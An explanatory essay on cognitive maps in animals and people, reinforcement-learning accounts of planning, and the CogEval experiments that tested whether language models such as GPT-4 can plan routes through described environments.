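# Cognitive maps, the prefrontal cortex and the claim that language models cannot plan

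## The claim that language models cannot plan, and what is needed to follow it

Psychologists and neuroscientists use "planning" to mean choosing actions by using a model of their consequences before acting. A rat gives a sign of planning when it finds its usual passage blocked and heads straight for another route it has never run, but not when it repeats a turn that was rewarded yesterday. Experimenters have studied this difference since the early twentieth century, first in rodents and later in people. In 2023, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues at Microsoft brought the same kind of test to language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT and similar programs. Their paper, *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, describes how they rewrote navigation and decision-making tasks as text and ran them on eight models, including GPT-4. They concluded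 that the models had no "out-of-the-box" planning ability. One prompt describes a lobby, six rooms and two chests with different sums of money, and the model has to choose which room to enter first.

The claim covers only "out-of-the-box" models, meaning models as the developer supplies them, given a written problem and no search program, extra memory or helper. Momennejad and colleagues granted that "various tricks" could improve the planning. They suggested that the models might lack a cognitive map, an internal representation of how the places or items in an environment relate to one another. A person or an animal can use such a map to work out routes they have never travelled.

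The heading "LLMs need a hippocampus and prefrontal cortex", near the end of the paper, is much less guarded. Neuroscientists associate these two brain structures with maps and control, respectively. The text under the heading is more cautious, covering only what applications "may benefit" from. The heading resembles the title of an earlier workshop paper, *Deep learning needs a prefrontal cortex* (Russin, O'Reilly and Bengio, 2020), which *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) cites. In the 2023 paper, the brain names stand for functions. Momennejad and colleagues called their notion of a cognitive ability functionalist, meaning that a system has the ability if it does the job, whatever it is made of.

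### What a language model does

A language model is a very large network of simple numerical units, joined by connections with adjustable strengths called weights. It works on tokens, which can be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a token is about four characters of English. Text is converted into a series of integers, one per token, and the model predicts which tokens should come next (Willison, 2023, *Understanding GPT tokenizers*).

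Almost all current language models are transformers. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) summarizes the design. The model assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers, and updates the vectors through a sequence of layers. In each layer, self-attention retrieves information from earlier positions in the text. From the last vector, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If a prompt describes a room 3 that opens into room 5, and the text now ends with "room 3 leads to room", a capable model puts most of its probability on "5". A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is, and at zero the program takes the most likely token nearly every time.

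The weights come from training. In pre-training, developers feed the network a huge amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network's prediction is wrong. In post-training, they turn this text predictor into a chat model, for instance by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Nobody writes a route-finding method into the network, so if it can find routes, the ability arose as a by-product of training. Momennejad and colleagues use "emergent" in this sense when they deny that the models have emergent planning.

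While it writes, the model can refer only to its context window, which holds the user's text and whatever the model has written so far. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to a "working memory" and contrasts it with the training data, which the model cannot look up and which survives only as an influence on the weights. Nothing that a user types changes the weights. The version of GPT-4 in the 2023 tests had a window of about 32,000 tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a million for Claude Fable 5.2, which is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context*. Even the older window had ample room for the small mazes of the 2023 tests. The model had the full description of the rooms in its window when it answered, whereas a rat has to learn its maze by walking through it.

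### Chains of thought and reasoning models

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. A transformer usually sends every token through the same number of layers, however hard the question is, so a model that must answer in its first few tokens can do only a small, fixed amount of computation. Writing the steps first helps because each step adds another pass through the network and stays in the context window, where later passes can build on it.

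*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A system without reasoning immediately answers "sugar cube" and then explains, line by line, why a sugar cube fits. A system with reasoning works through the lines first, tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, notices the reference to morning, and settles on a coffee bean. Both responses contain an explanation, but in the first it comes after the answer and so cannot affect it.

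In 2023, users mostly had to ask for a chain of thought, either by telling the model to think step by step or by including a few worked examples in the prompt. Momennejad and colleagues tried a version of this on GPT-4, adding short descriptions of standard search procedures to some prompts, with mixed results.

Reasoning models are trained to write chains of thought. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, and outlined the method in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). The method is reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to write the kinds of steps that lead to rewarded answers. It suits mathematics and programming well because a program can check whether a final answer is right. According to OpenAI, o1 learned in this way to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when the current one was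 failing.

OpenAI also found that o1's accuracy rose with the amount of training and with the computation used while answering, which is usually called inference-time compute (or test-time compute). A developer can increase inference-time compute by having the model write a longer chain or make many separate attempts at the same problem. On the 2024 AIME, a fifteen-question exam for the strongest American high-school mathematics students, the chat model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when the answer came from a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000.

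Users often do not see the chain of thought. For o1, OpenAI chose to show a summary written by the model instead of the raw steps. The steps still take up room in the context window, and in Anthropic's models "thinking" tokens count towards it like any other text. As far as developers have disclosed, reasoning models are the same kind of network as their predecessors and still produce one token after another. They differ in their training and in how much they write before answering. All eight models in the 2023 study came before this change.

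### The hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex

The hippocampus is a curved structure deep in each temporal lobe. People and other mammals need it to form new memories and to map space and other relations. The prefrontal cortex is the front part of the frontal lobes. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) lists working memory, top-down attention and cognitive control among the capacities that depend on it. Cognitive control, also called executive control, means keeping a goal active and letting it override habit or distraction. The hippocampus and prefrontal cortex work together in planning. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* sketches one division of labour, in which the prefrontal cortex maintains and updates an estimate of the current situation while regions such as the hippocampus supply it with information. Damage to both hippocampi leaves people largely unable to form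 lasting memories of new events, and rats with such damage do badly at finding a hidden goal from an unfamiliar starting point. Prefrontal damage can be harder to spot. In an interview with Microsoft Research, Momennejad described patients who do as well as before on an IQ test but have trouble keeping a job or a relationship. The deficit also depends on which part of the prefrontal cortex is injured. She associated the dorsolateral part with working memory and simple plans, the ventromedial part with predicting the next state and its value, and the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, with monitoring for errors.

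### The argument in four premises

Momennejad and colleagues did not set their case out as a numbered argument. Put together from the 2023 paper and the work that followed it, and in a stronger form than some of their own sentences, it runs like this:

1. Flexible planning needs a map of the environment and a control process that uses the map to reach a goal.
2. Language models fail behavioural tests of both.
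3. The failures show that the abilities are absent, and not merely weak in the models of the day.
4. The absence comes from the architecture, so engineers must add separate components to supply what is missing.

Premise 1 is a theoretical claim drawn from decades of work on animals and people. It is partly a matter of definition, since Momennejad and colleagues regard the essence of planning as capturing a structure and using it to lay out a path step by step.

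Premise 2, that the models fail the tests, is the empirical finding. For the eight models of 2023 it rests on scores, and anyone can repeat the tests on a newer model. The evidence on control is less direct than the evidence on maps. It comes largely from a contrast that *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) points out: a model can often do each part of a planning task when asked for that part alone, such as recognising that two rooms have no door between them, and still include an impossible move in its plan.

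Premise 3 is an inference, because no score can show directly that an ability is absent. Momennejad and colleagues reasoned from the kinds of mistakes the models made. The models listed the connections between rooms correctly, but then gave routes that used nonexistent doors, went in loops, or took a long way to an adjacent room. The researchers argued that a system with a usable map would not be so inconsistent. In the abstract, they write that their findings "do not support the idea" of emergent planning, but in the summary they state flatly that the models do not have it.

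Premise 4 combines an inference about why language models fail with a forecast that they will keep failing until someone builds in the missing functions. The 2023 paper is tentative on this point, as the qualifications under its famous heading show. Later statements go further. In *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, a recorded Microsoft talk, Easterbrook and Momennejad present the research as a blueprint for future architectures "beyond transformers".

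Some of these premises could be true while others are false. A model might fail every test because it is too small, or because its training never rewarded careful route-finding. The finding in premise 2 would then be correct, but the inference in premise 3 would not follow. Or the models of 2023 might lack the ability while a later transformer with different training has it, in which case the architecture was not the obstacle. A system might even pass the tests without having anything that deserves to be called a map, which would count against premise 1.

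### Dates

The evidence for and against these premises comes from models of very different ages, and a test's date often matters as much as its design.

- 25 September 2023: Momennejad and colleagues post their results on eight models.
- Autumn 2023: Mondal and colleagues propose what became the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP), in which several prompted copies of a language model divide the work of planning between them.
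- 12 September 2024: OpenAI releases o1-preview.
- July 2025: Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reach gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solving five of the six problems.
- 2025: *Nature Communications* publishes the journal version of MAP, under the title *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*.
- February 2026: *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces recent gains increasingly to post-training and inference-time compute, where earlier gains had come largely from bigger models and more pre-training.
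- October 2026: Qin and colleagues report an internal organisation "analogous to a cognitive map" in openly available transformers, the larger of which could infer relationships that the prompt left unstated.

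## What a cognitive map is and how behaviour reveals one

The phrase "cognitive map" comes from Edward Tolman, an American psychologist who studied rats in mazes. Many psychologists of his time explained maze learning by reinforcement, meaning that a reward makes an animal more likely to repeat what it has just done. In *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948), Tolman gathered experiments that were hard to explain this way.

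Some of the experiments concerned latent learning, which does not show until the animal has a use for it. In 1930, Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days with no food at the end, and the rats kept entering dead ends. On the eleventh day the experimenters put food in the last box. Almost at once, these rats made as few errors as rats that had found food there from the start, so they had evidently learned the layout without any reward. In other experiments, described in *What is a cognitive map?* by Behrens, Muller and colleagues, Tolman's group blocked the old routes and the rats found new ones. Tolman allowed that maps could differ in breadth. A narrow "strip" map covers one path to the food and fails as soon as the starting point moves, while a comprehensive map still works.

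Philosophers and psychologists usually present Tolman's 1948 paper as his break with behaviourism and the start of a psychology of inner representations. Delmore, in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that this interpretation badly distorts the paper by reading later psychology into it. On either view, the detailed theory of what the map contains and where the brain stores it came later.

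### A map in the hippocampus

John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel proposed that theory in their 1978 book *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*. In a summary of the book, O'Keefe and Nadel (1979) complained that Tolman had used the idea in a "loose and ill-defined way". In their theory, the map is a set of representations of places, joined by rules that encode the distances and directions between them. Two or three stimuli in a distinctive arrangement are enough to identify a place. Most places have many such arrangements, so an animal can still know where it is when any one landmark is missing. The animal builds the map while exploring, and works out the distances and directions from its own movements.

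A cognitive map describes the world from no particular viewpoint, which O'Keefe and Nadel illustrated with a billiard table. Someone who sees a red ball to the left of a blue one and then walks round to the far side sees the red ball on the right, though neither ball has moved relative to the table. The map records where the balls are relative to the table, not to the viewer.

O'Keefe and Nadel contrasted the map with simpler "taxon" systems, which follow rules such as "go to the light" or "turn right at the corner". These systems learn in small increments and easily confuse similar cues. The map records a cue and its place all at once, keeps similar things distinct if they are in different places, and lets the animal head for a spot it cannot see. The theory therefore predicts that an animal with hippocampal damage should still be able to follow a cue or repeat a turn, but not learn places.

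The physiological evidence began with place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that are active mainly when a rat is in one particular part of its enclosure. Researchers later found grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, the main gateway to the hippocampus. Each grid cell is active at many spots, which together form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. The two discoveries won a Nobel Prize in 2014. A place cell on its own shows only that the brain can tell one spot from another. Grid cells are better evidence that the brain stores relations between spots. Behrens and colleagues point out that when an animal is moved to a different box, two place cells with neighbouring spots in the first box will probably not be neighbours in the second, whereas grid cells from the same group keep their arrangement relative to one another. The grid seems to represent what all flat spaces have in common.

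### Maps of birds, tones and friends

Tolman meant his map to cover all kinds of knowledge. O'Keefe and Nadel proposed that people build spatial maps in one half of the brain and "semantic" maps, which support language, in the other. But most experiments were about space until well into this century.

Behrens and colleagues review several experiments that were not about physical space. In one, people in a brain scanner watched a cartoon bird whose neck and legs grew and shrank, and had to predict when it would match one of several target birds. Each possible bird is a point on a plane with neck length on one axis and leg length on the other, so changing the bird's shape corresponds to moving across the plane in some direction. When people move through a virtual landscape, the signal in their entorhinal cortex rises and falls six times as their direction of travel goes through a full circle,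 which is an indirect sign of the triangular grid. The experimenters found the same sixfold pattern for directions on the bird plane, in both the entorhinal cortex and the ventral frontal cortex. In another experiment, rats held down a lever while a tone rose in pitch, and released it at a target pitch for a reward. Cells in the hippocampus responded to particular frequencies much as place cells respond to particular spots.

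Birds and tones vary smoothly, like positions on a floor, but friendships and family ties do not. Peer, Brunec and colleagues note in *Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs* that a person could represent a social group either by placing each member on scales of personality or by storing who is connected to whom, a form that has no distances or angles.

### What separates a map from a route or a list

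The definition that Momennejad and colleagues use covers all these cases because it mentions only relations, not space. According to *Metric information in cognitive maps*, route knowledge becomes a map once the navigator has integrated many places and routes and can infer new routes from parts of old ones.

The six rooms from the 2023 prompts illustrate the distinctions. One door from a lobby opens into room 1, which leads to room 3 and then to room 5, where a chest holds 10 dollars. Another door from the lobby opens into room 2, which leads to room 4 and then to room 6, where a chest holds 50 dollars.

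A remembered route, such as "lobby, 2, 4, 6", leads to the 50 dollars but is of little use if the door between 4 and 6 jams. A list of neighbouring pairs (1–3, 3–5, 2–4, 4–6) contains every connection between the numbered rooms, but finding out that room 1 leads to the 10 dollars requires joining two pairs. The list therefore serves as a map only for a system that can chain the pairs when needed, which is roughly how Qin and colleagues describe the storage inside the language models they examined. A survey map, like a floor plan, gives each room a position in a common coordinate system. It adds distances and compass directions, which make it possible to work out straight-line shortcuts, but choosing between rooms 1 and 2 requires none of this.

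### Coordinates or a graph

Neuroscientists disagree about which of these forms the brain's map takes. O'Keefe and Nadel held that it is Euclidean, meaning that it obeys ordinary school geometry. *New Approaches to 3D Vision* lists this among the claims they made that went beyond Tolman's. Their opponents think that people store a graph, in which places are nodes and paths are links, with no common coordinates. In a labelled graph, the links and junctions also carry rough local lengths and angles, which need not be consistent with one another.

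Human errors are evidence for the graph. Peer and colleagues report that people remember street corners as closer to right angles than they are, and may judge the distance from A to B differently from the distance from B to A. Some cannot point towards unseen landmarks in a place they have known for years. People have also learned to get around virtual mazes that could not exist, and many did not report noticing anything odd. In one, an invisible "wormhole" moves the walker to another part of the maze while the view stays continuous. A graph can represent such a maze, but no single floor plan can. Peer and colleagues caution that participants may expect a normal building and blame the oddities on their own inattention.

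Chrastil and Warren (2014), in *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, tested the graph idea. Volunteers wearing a headset walked freely for ten minutes through a virtual hedge maze containing eight objects. They then had to walk from one object to another by the shortest route. On 40% of the trials, a barrier blocked one of the shortest paths. The 32 participants in the analysis reached the right object on 53% of the ordinary trials and 60% of the detour trials, against 12.5% by chance. On 63% of the successful ordinary trials and 90% of the successful detour trials, the participant took a route they had never walked before.

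New routes alone do not prove much, since lost people also take them. On ordinary trials, failures involved new routes about as often as successes did. Detours are more informative, because people who succeeded on them took new routes significantly more often than those who failed (90% against 72%). In an earlier study of the same maze, Chrastil and Warren asked participants to take straight-line shortcuts, which require something like a floor plan. The average error was around 70 degrees, compared with 90 for random guessing, and only about one participant in eight came within roughly 20 degrees.

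The evidence for coordinates comes from grid cells and brain imaging. In one study that Peer and colleagues discuss, activity in the front of the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex followed the straight-line distance between places, while activity further back in the hippocampus followed the distance along the path. The evidence from grid cells is weaker than it first seems. *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment* points out that researchers discovered these cells in small, flat, uniform enclosures, and that findings from more natural settings fit the theory less well.

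Behaviour alone may not show whether someone has a graph or a coordinate map. According to *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments*, the labels on a graph could become so accurate with experience that someone using it would point at hidden objects as well as someone using a coordinate map. Peer and colleagues conclude that people have both forms and use whichever suits the environment and the task. A graph is enough for a problem like the six rooms.

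### Three ways to choose

An animal that knows its surroundings still has to turn that knowledge into a choice. The theory of reinforcement learning offers three main ways to do this. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, compare them in detail. In a slightly simplified notation, the common ingredients are these:

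- s is a state, here a room, and s′ is a state that may follow it.
- R(s) is the reward that the agent collects in state s.
- T(s, s′) is the probability that s′ comes immediately after s, given the agent's usual way of choosing (its policy).
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. It shrinks a reward for every step that the agent has to wait.
- V(s) is the value of state s: all the reward that the agent can expect from s onwards, after discounting.

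These quantities obey one equation, in which Σ means a sum over all possible next states:

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s, s′) V(s′)

In words, a room is worth what it contains plus the discounted worth of whatever comes next.

**Model-free** agents store only V. After each step from s to s′, they compute a prediction error, δ = R(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), and add αδ to V(s), where α is the learning rate. Many neuroscientists think that dopamine neurons signal an error of this kind. Choosing takes very little computation because the agent only compares stored numbers. But the agent is slow to learn how a reward affects the values of earlier rooms. Even with α set to 1, an agent whose values start at zero needs three walks through rooms 1, 3 and 5 before room 1 has its proper value, since each walk passes the value back by one room.

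**Model-based** agents store R and T, the contents of each room and the doors between them. When they have to choose, they calculate the values by working through the equation step by step. They can immediately use anything they have learned about any room, but every decision requires computation, and the amount grows quickly as the environment gets larger.

The **successor representation** lies in between. The agent stores a table M, whose entry M(s, s′) is the number of visits to s′ that it expects after starting in s. A visit t steps in the future counts as γ to the power t, and being in s at the start counts as one visit to s. If T is a matrix (a square table of numbers) and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then

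M = I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + … = (I − γT)⁻¹

The matrix T² holds the probabilities of getting from one state to another in two steps, T³ in three steps, and so on, so the sum adds up all the discounted future visits. The matrix inverse, written with the exponent −1, gives the same total in one operation. The values are then V = MR, where R is now the column of rewards in all the states. The agent keeps its knowledge of where states lead, in M, separate from its knowledge of their rewards, in R.

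This mathematics also suggests an explanation of grid cells. Behrens and colleagues describe how the eigenvectors of T are periodic and grid-like when the states are positions on a flat floor. These eigenvectors are basic patterns from which one can rebuild T, T² and all its higher powers, so an agent that had them could calculate how far apart two places are without simulating the walk between them.

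### The six rooms, worked through

Let γ be 0.9. Every room has at most one exit, and the walk ends at the chest. The model-based agent therefore gives room 5 a value of 10, room 3 a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and room 1 a value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. On the other side, it gives room 6 a value of 50, room 4 a value of 45, and room 2 a value of 40.5. A model-free agent that has walked both ways often enough has stored the same values.

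The successor agent has this table for the first four rooms:

| Starting from | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Room 5 | Room 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Room 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Room 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Room 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

Only rooms 5 and 6 contain money, so room 1 is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and room 2 is worth 0.81 × 50 = 40.5. All three agents enter room 2, so we can't tell them apart by their behaviour.

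A revaluation test separates them by changing something deep in the building and letting the agent discover it without passing through the lobby or the first rooms. In reward revaluation, for example, the agent starts in room 3 and walks on to find 100 dollars in room 5. It then starts in room 4 and finds the usual 50 in room 6. The model-free agent raises its value for room 5 to 100 and eventually its value for room 3 to 90. Room 1 leads only to room 3, but its value stays at 8.1 because the agent has not stepped from room 1 into room 3 since the change. Back in the lobby, the agent wrongly picks room 2. The successor agent changes one entry in R, multiplies again, and gets 0.81 × 100 = 81 for room 1. It and the model-based agent both switch to room 1.

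In transition revaluation, the prizes are the original ones but the doors are swapped. The agent starts in room 3 and finds that it now leads to room 6, then starts in room 4 and finds that it leads to room 5. Room 1 is now the way to the 50 dollars. The successor agent corrects its rows for rooms 3 and 4, and correctly values room 3 at 45. But its row for room 1 still has 0.81 under room 5 and 0 under room 6, because that row changes only when the agent starts from room 1 again. So it computes the old values, 8.1 for room 1 and 40.5 for room 2, and picks room 2. The model-based agent follows the new doors and picks room 1.

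| Agent | After the prize in room 5 rises to 100 | After rooms 3 and 4 swap exits |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Room 1: 8.1; room 2: 40.5. Picks 2, wrong | Room 1: 8.1; room 2: 40.5. Picks 2, wrong |
| Successor | Room 1: 81; room 2: 40.5. Picks 1, right | Room 1: 8.1; room 2: 40.5. Picks 2, wrong |
| Model-based | Room 1: 81; room 2: 40.5. Picks 1, right | Room 1: 40.5; room 2: 8.1. Picks 1, right |

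Russek and colleagues found the same split when they simulated Tolman's tasks on a grid. Their successor agent solved latent learning at the first attempt, because it had learned M while exploring and needed only the location of the food. But it failed the detour task. After they blocked the usual path, it still walked up to the barrier, and no setting of the learning rates or other parameters changed this. Latent learning is the most famous evidence for cognitive maps, but an agent can solve it without ever thinking ahead step by step, so detours are the harder test.

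An agent fails this test if it stores M and corrects it only for the rooms it walks through. An agent that keeps T as well, and recomputes M as (I − γT)⁻¹ before each choice, chooses correctly after the doors are swapped. Russek and colleagues also describe an agent that replays remembered steps while it rests, which carries the correction back to the earlier rooms. Judged only by its behaviour on this test, either of these two agents could be mistaken for a model-based planner.

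### The same test on people

If people rely partly on a stored table of successors, they should adapt better to changed rewards than to changed connections. The other two methods don't predict this difference, because a purely model-free person would adapt to neither change and a purely model-based person would adapt to both. Momennejad and colleagues reported two experiments testing this prediction in 2017, six years before the work on language models.

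In the first, 58 people each played twenty games. In the first phase of each game, they watched two sequences of three images, each ending in a reward, without making any moves. They then rated which starting image led to more money. In the second phase, every sequence began at the middle image. In some games the final rewards had changed places, in others the middle images now led to each other's final images, and in a control condition nothing had changed. Finally, the participants again rated the starting images, which they had not seen since the first phase. The measure was how far their preference had moved towards the starting image that was now better.

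Preferences moved more after reward changes than after transition changes. The difference was 2.9 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But transition changes also moved preferences far more than the control condition did, by 9 standard errors, so participants were not just relying on an outdated table. They were slowest to answer after transition changes. A mix of the successor representation and model-based computation could account for the pattern, and the slow answers would fit people using the more laborious model-based computation when the successor representation no longer works.

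The gap might only mean that new connections are harder to learn than new rewards. To test this, the second experiment, in which people chose their own way through the rooms of a castle, added a condition where only the rewards changed, but a different choice in the middle room became the best one. People had only rewards to learn, but a stored table would still reflect the old choice, so relying on it should cause mistakes just as it does after a change of doors. People again adapted better to simple reward changes than to changes of doors.

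*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes that researchers traditionally took success after either kind of change as a sign of model-based learning. The human results show that this inference is too simple. Success after a reward change could also come from a stored table. People with working maps have some trouble after a transition change, so such trouble does not show that someone has no map at all.

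Researchers don't yet know how people build the table. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, write that most researchers have assumed the step-by-step rule, in which each state's entries are updated from those of the next state. They used people's trial-by-trial reaction times to compare this rule with others that also update the entries for states visited several steps earlier.

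## The CogEval experiments on eight language models

The building with two corridors is one of six environments that Momennejad and colleagues turned into text for their 2023 study. All six come from earlier experiments on people. The researchers stress that their method, CogEval, is a protocol for testing any cognitive ability, not a benchmark for ranking models. A researcher who follows it first defines the ability, then picks tasks that psychologists already accept as measures of it. Each task comes in several versions and runs many times, with control conditions, so that researchers don't mistake a quirk of one prompt for an ability or the lack of one. This study tested the ability to work out the structure of an environment from a description and use it to choose a route.

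### Environments and tasks

In the second environment the two corridors are twice as long, with twelve rooms in all, and a door does not always lead to the same room. The third is a small branching tree with seven nodes. The remaining three are community graphs, with 15, 16 and 21 nodes, in which dense clusters of nodes are joined by only a few links. Psychologists had used these graphs to study how people divide experience into events, come to share memories in groups, and draw inferences from what they have learned.

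The researchers gave the graphs three kinds of content, which they call domains. The nodes could be rooms numbered in order, places whose names have no useful order, or people connected by social ties. A model that does well only with numbered rooms may be relying on the order of the numbers instead of how the rooms connect.

The experiments used fifteen tasks. Five required finding a route through an unchanged environment, either to the largest reward or to a node one, two, three or any number of steps away. Two tasks changed the rewards and two changed the connections, following the logic of the revaluation tests. Four offered a shortcut, and two blocked a door to force a detour. The researchers ran the tasks at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 because they did not know beforehand whether randomness would spoil a plan or help a model out of a dead end.

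Momennejad and colleagues had API access to OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and text-davinci-003, and ran each prompt 30 times on these models at each temperature. They ran each prompt once per temperature on the other five models: Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude 1, a Cohere model, Meta's LLaMA-13B, and Alpaca-7B, a small LLaMA model that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. They report an average of 7.1 runs for each combination of model, temperature, graph, domain and task.

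Momennejad and colleagues are inconsistent about how many models they tested. They name eight in the abstract but write "10 LLMs" in the methods and above the table of scores. That table has nine columns, and the extra one is for pythia-20b, which they do not list anywhere among the models they evaluated. Their statistical analysis has seven degrees of freedom for the choice of model, which fits eight models, so eight is the best count.

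### What the models read

The basic prompt describes the six rooms as two complete walks from the lobby, one to each chest, followed by the question of which room to choose. A second message then changes the setup. In one detour task, a new room 7 appears off the lobby and leads to room 8, which leads to room 6. The regular door to the room with the most money is now blocked, and the model has to choose a room from the lobby again. The right answer is room 7. In another version, the new rooms lead to a spot from which one can teleport anywhere.

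The wording of one shortcut task is ambiguous. A new room 7 leads straight to room 6, and the question is which room from the lobby leads to the path with the most money. The researchers define the shortcut as the best solution, but room 2 still leads to the same 50 dollars. A model that answers "room 2" may have represented the building's layout correctly but missed that path length counted.

The prompts for the community graphs give only single connections, such as which room opens into which, instead of describing whole walks. To find a route across several rooms, the model has to join the connections itself.

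The researchers also had to rule out contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test questions or their answers in its training text. They avoided two sets of test problems that were public before GPT-4. Their prompts were new, and the human experiments behind them had used videos or sequences of images, not text. They also referred GPT-4 to a particular figure in one of the original papers and asked it to explain the experiment and draw the map, but it could do neither. This check is not conclusive, since a model may have learned something that it can't reproduce on request. But contamination would mostly raise scores, so it is unlikely to explain the models' failures.

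### The scores

A score is the number of correct answers in a conversation divided by the number possible, averaged over graphs, domains, temperatures and runs. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B serve as weaker models for comparison.

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step path | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Two-step path | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Three-step path | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Path of n steps | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
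| Path to the largest reward | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Reward revaluation | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Transition revaluation | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Policy revaluation | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Shortcut, no teleportation | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Detour, no teleportation | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.19 |

GPT-4 almost always found a neighbouring room, but its score dropped quickly with distance. The drop is too steep to come from small errors adding up. With a 1% chance of error at each step, GPT-4 would still complete 97% of three-step paths, but it completed about half. It recognised connections easily but had trouble choosing which ones to put together.

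GPT-4 scores lowest on policy revaluation, where new rewards change the best choice partway along the route, as in the castle experiment. Its scores on reward and transition revaluation differ only slightly, and GPT-3.5 does slightly better on transition revaluation. Neither model shows the clear advantage humans have when rewards change rather than transitions.

The middling scores are hard to interpret because the odds of guessing correctly differ between environments. In the building with two corridors, the basic task offers only two rooms to choose from, so random guessing would be right half the time. In a 15-room graph, a guessed route would almost never be right. The table averages over both kinds of environment, so a score of 0.60 could reflect perfect answers in some and total failure in others.

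The spread of the scores supports the same conclusion. Momennejad and colleagues report a second number beside each average, such as 0.38 for GPT-4 on three-step paths, and label it a standard error. With 30 runs, the standard error of a score between 0 and 1 cannot exceed about 0.1, so the number is almost certainly a standard deviation, and a standard deviation of 0.38 means that scores varied greatly between conversations.

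GPT-4 was not always the best model. GPT-3.5 and text-davinci-003 both scored 0.66 on the path to the largest reward, against 0.58 for GPT-4, and Claude 1 beat GPT-4 on shortcuts with 0.62. Oddly, text-davinci-003 scored 0.16 on two-step paths but 0.58 on three-step paths. This is hard to explain by any planning ability, and the mix of prompts or the scoring may be responsible.

An extra instruction to reason step by step made a large difference in one condition, shortcuts without teleportation. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 rose from just over 0.5 to a perfect 1.00, while text-davinci-003 fell from 0.49 to 0.09. On shortcuts with teleportation, GPT-4 did not improve. The perfect scores have a spread of zero, so they may come from a narrower set of prompts than the scores without the instruction.

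### The shape of the graph mattered most

To find out what affected the scores, the researchers used logistic regression, which estimates the odds of a correct answer from several factors at once. They added the factors one after another and measured how much each improved the fit, using a statistic called chi-squared. The graph contributed most (3,432), followed by the choice of language model (2,358), the type of task (2,080) and the domain (459). Temperature contributed 1.3, which is no more than chance would produce.

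The interaction between graph and task added another 1,651, so a model that could handle detours in one environment might fail at them in another. Momennejad and colleagues considered this lack of robustness, rather than any single average, their main result.

The models' performance depended on more than the size of the graph. They did worse on the seven-node tree than on the long corridors with twelve rooms. They also did worse on the 15-node community graph than on the 16-node one, which has more paths between its clusters.

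These figures need some caution because Momennejad and colleagues report different ones in the supplement to the conference paper, 7,247 for the graph and 689 for the choice of model, and do not explain the difference from the main table. The two sets may come from different rounds of analysis. In both, the graph has the largest figure by a wide margin and temperature has no detectable effect.

Temperature did matter in a side experiment on GPT-4. The researchers gave it graphs of three linked groups with five nodes each and asked it to work out which nodes belonged together. The groups began as simple chains, and the researchers added links until every node was connected to all the others in its group. They compared GPT-4's answers with those of a standard algorithm for finding such groups. GPT-4 did better as the groups became denser and worse as the temperature rose. Denser groups did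 not, however, make it easier to find a path from one group to another.

### Telling GPT-4 how to search

Breadth-first search and depth-first search are decades-old algorithms for finding a path through a graph. Breadth-first search visits all the places one step from the start, then all those two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal, so the first path it finds is a shortest one. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end before backing up to try another, so it may find a longer path before a shortest one.

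Momennejad and colleagues added a short description of one of these procedures, and advice to think carefully, to some of GPT-4's prompts. They tested this on the 15-node community graph, running each prompt 30 times at each temperature. Both descriptions improved GPT-4's paths within a cluster at all temperatures. Both also helped it count the clusters at temperatures of 0 and 0.5, but less so at 1. Only breadth-first search at a temperature of 0.5 helped it find the shortest path to a node one cluster away, and only slightly.

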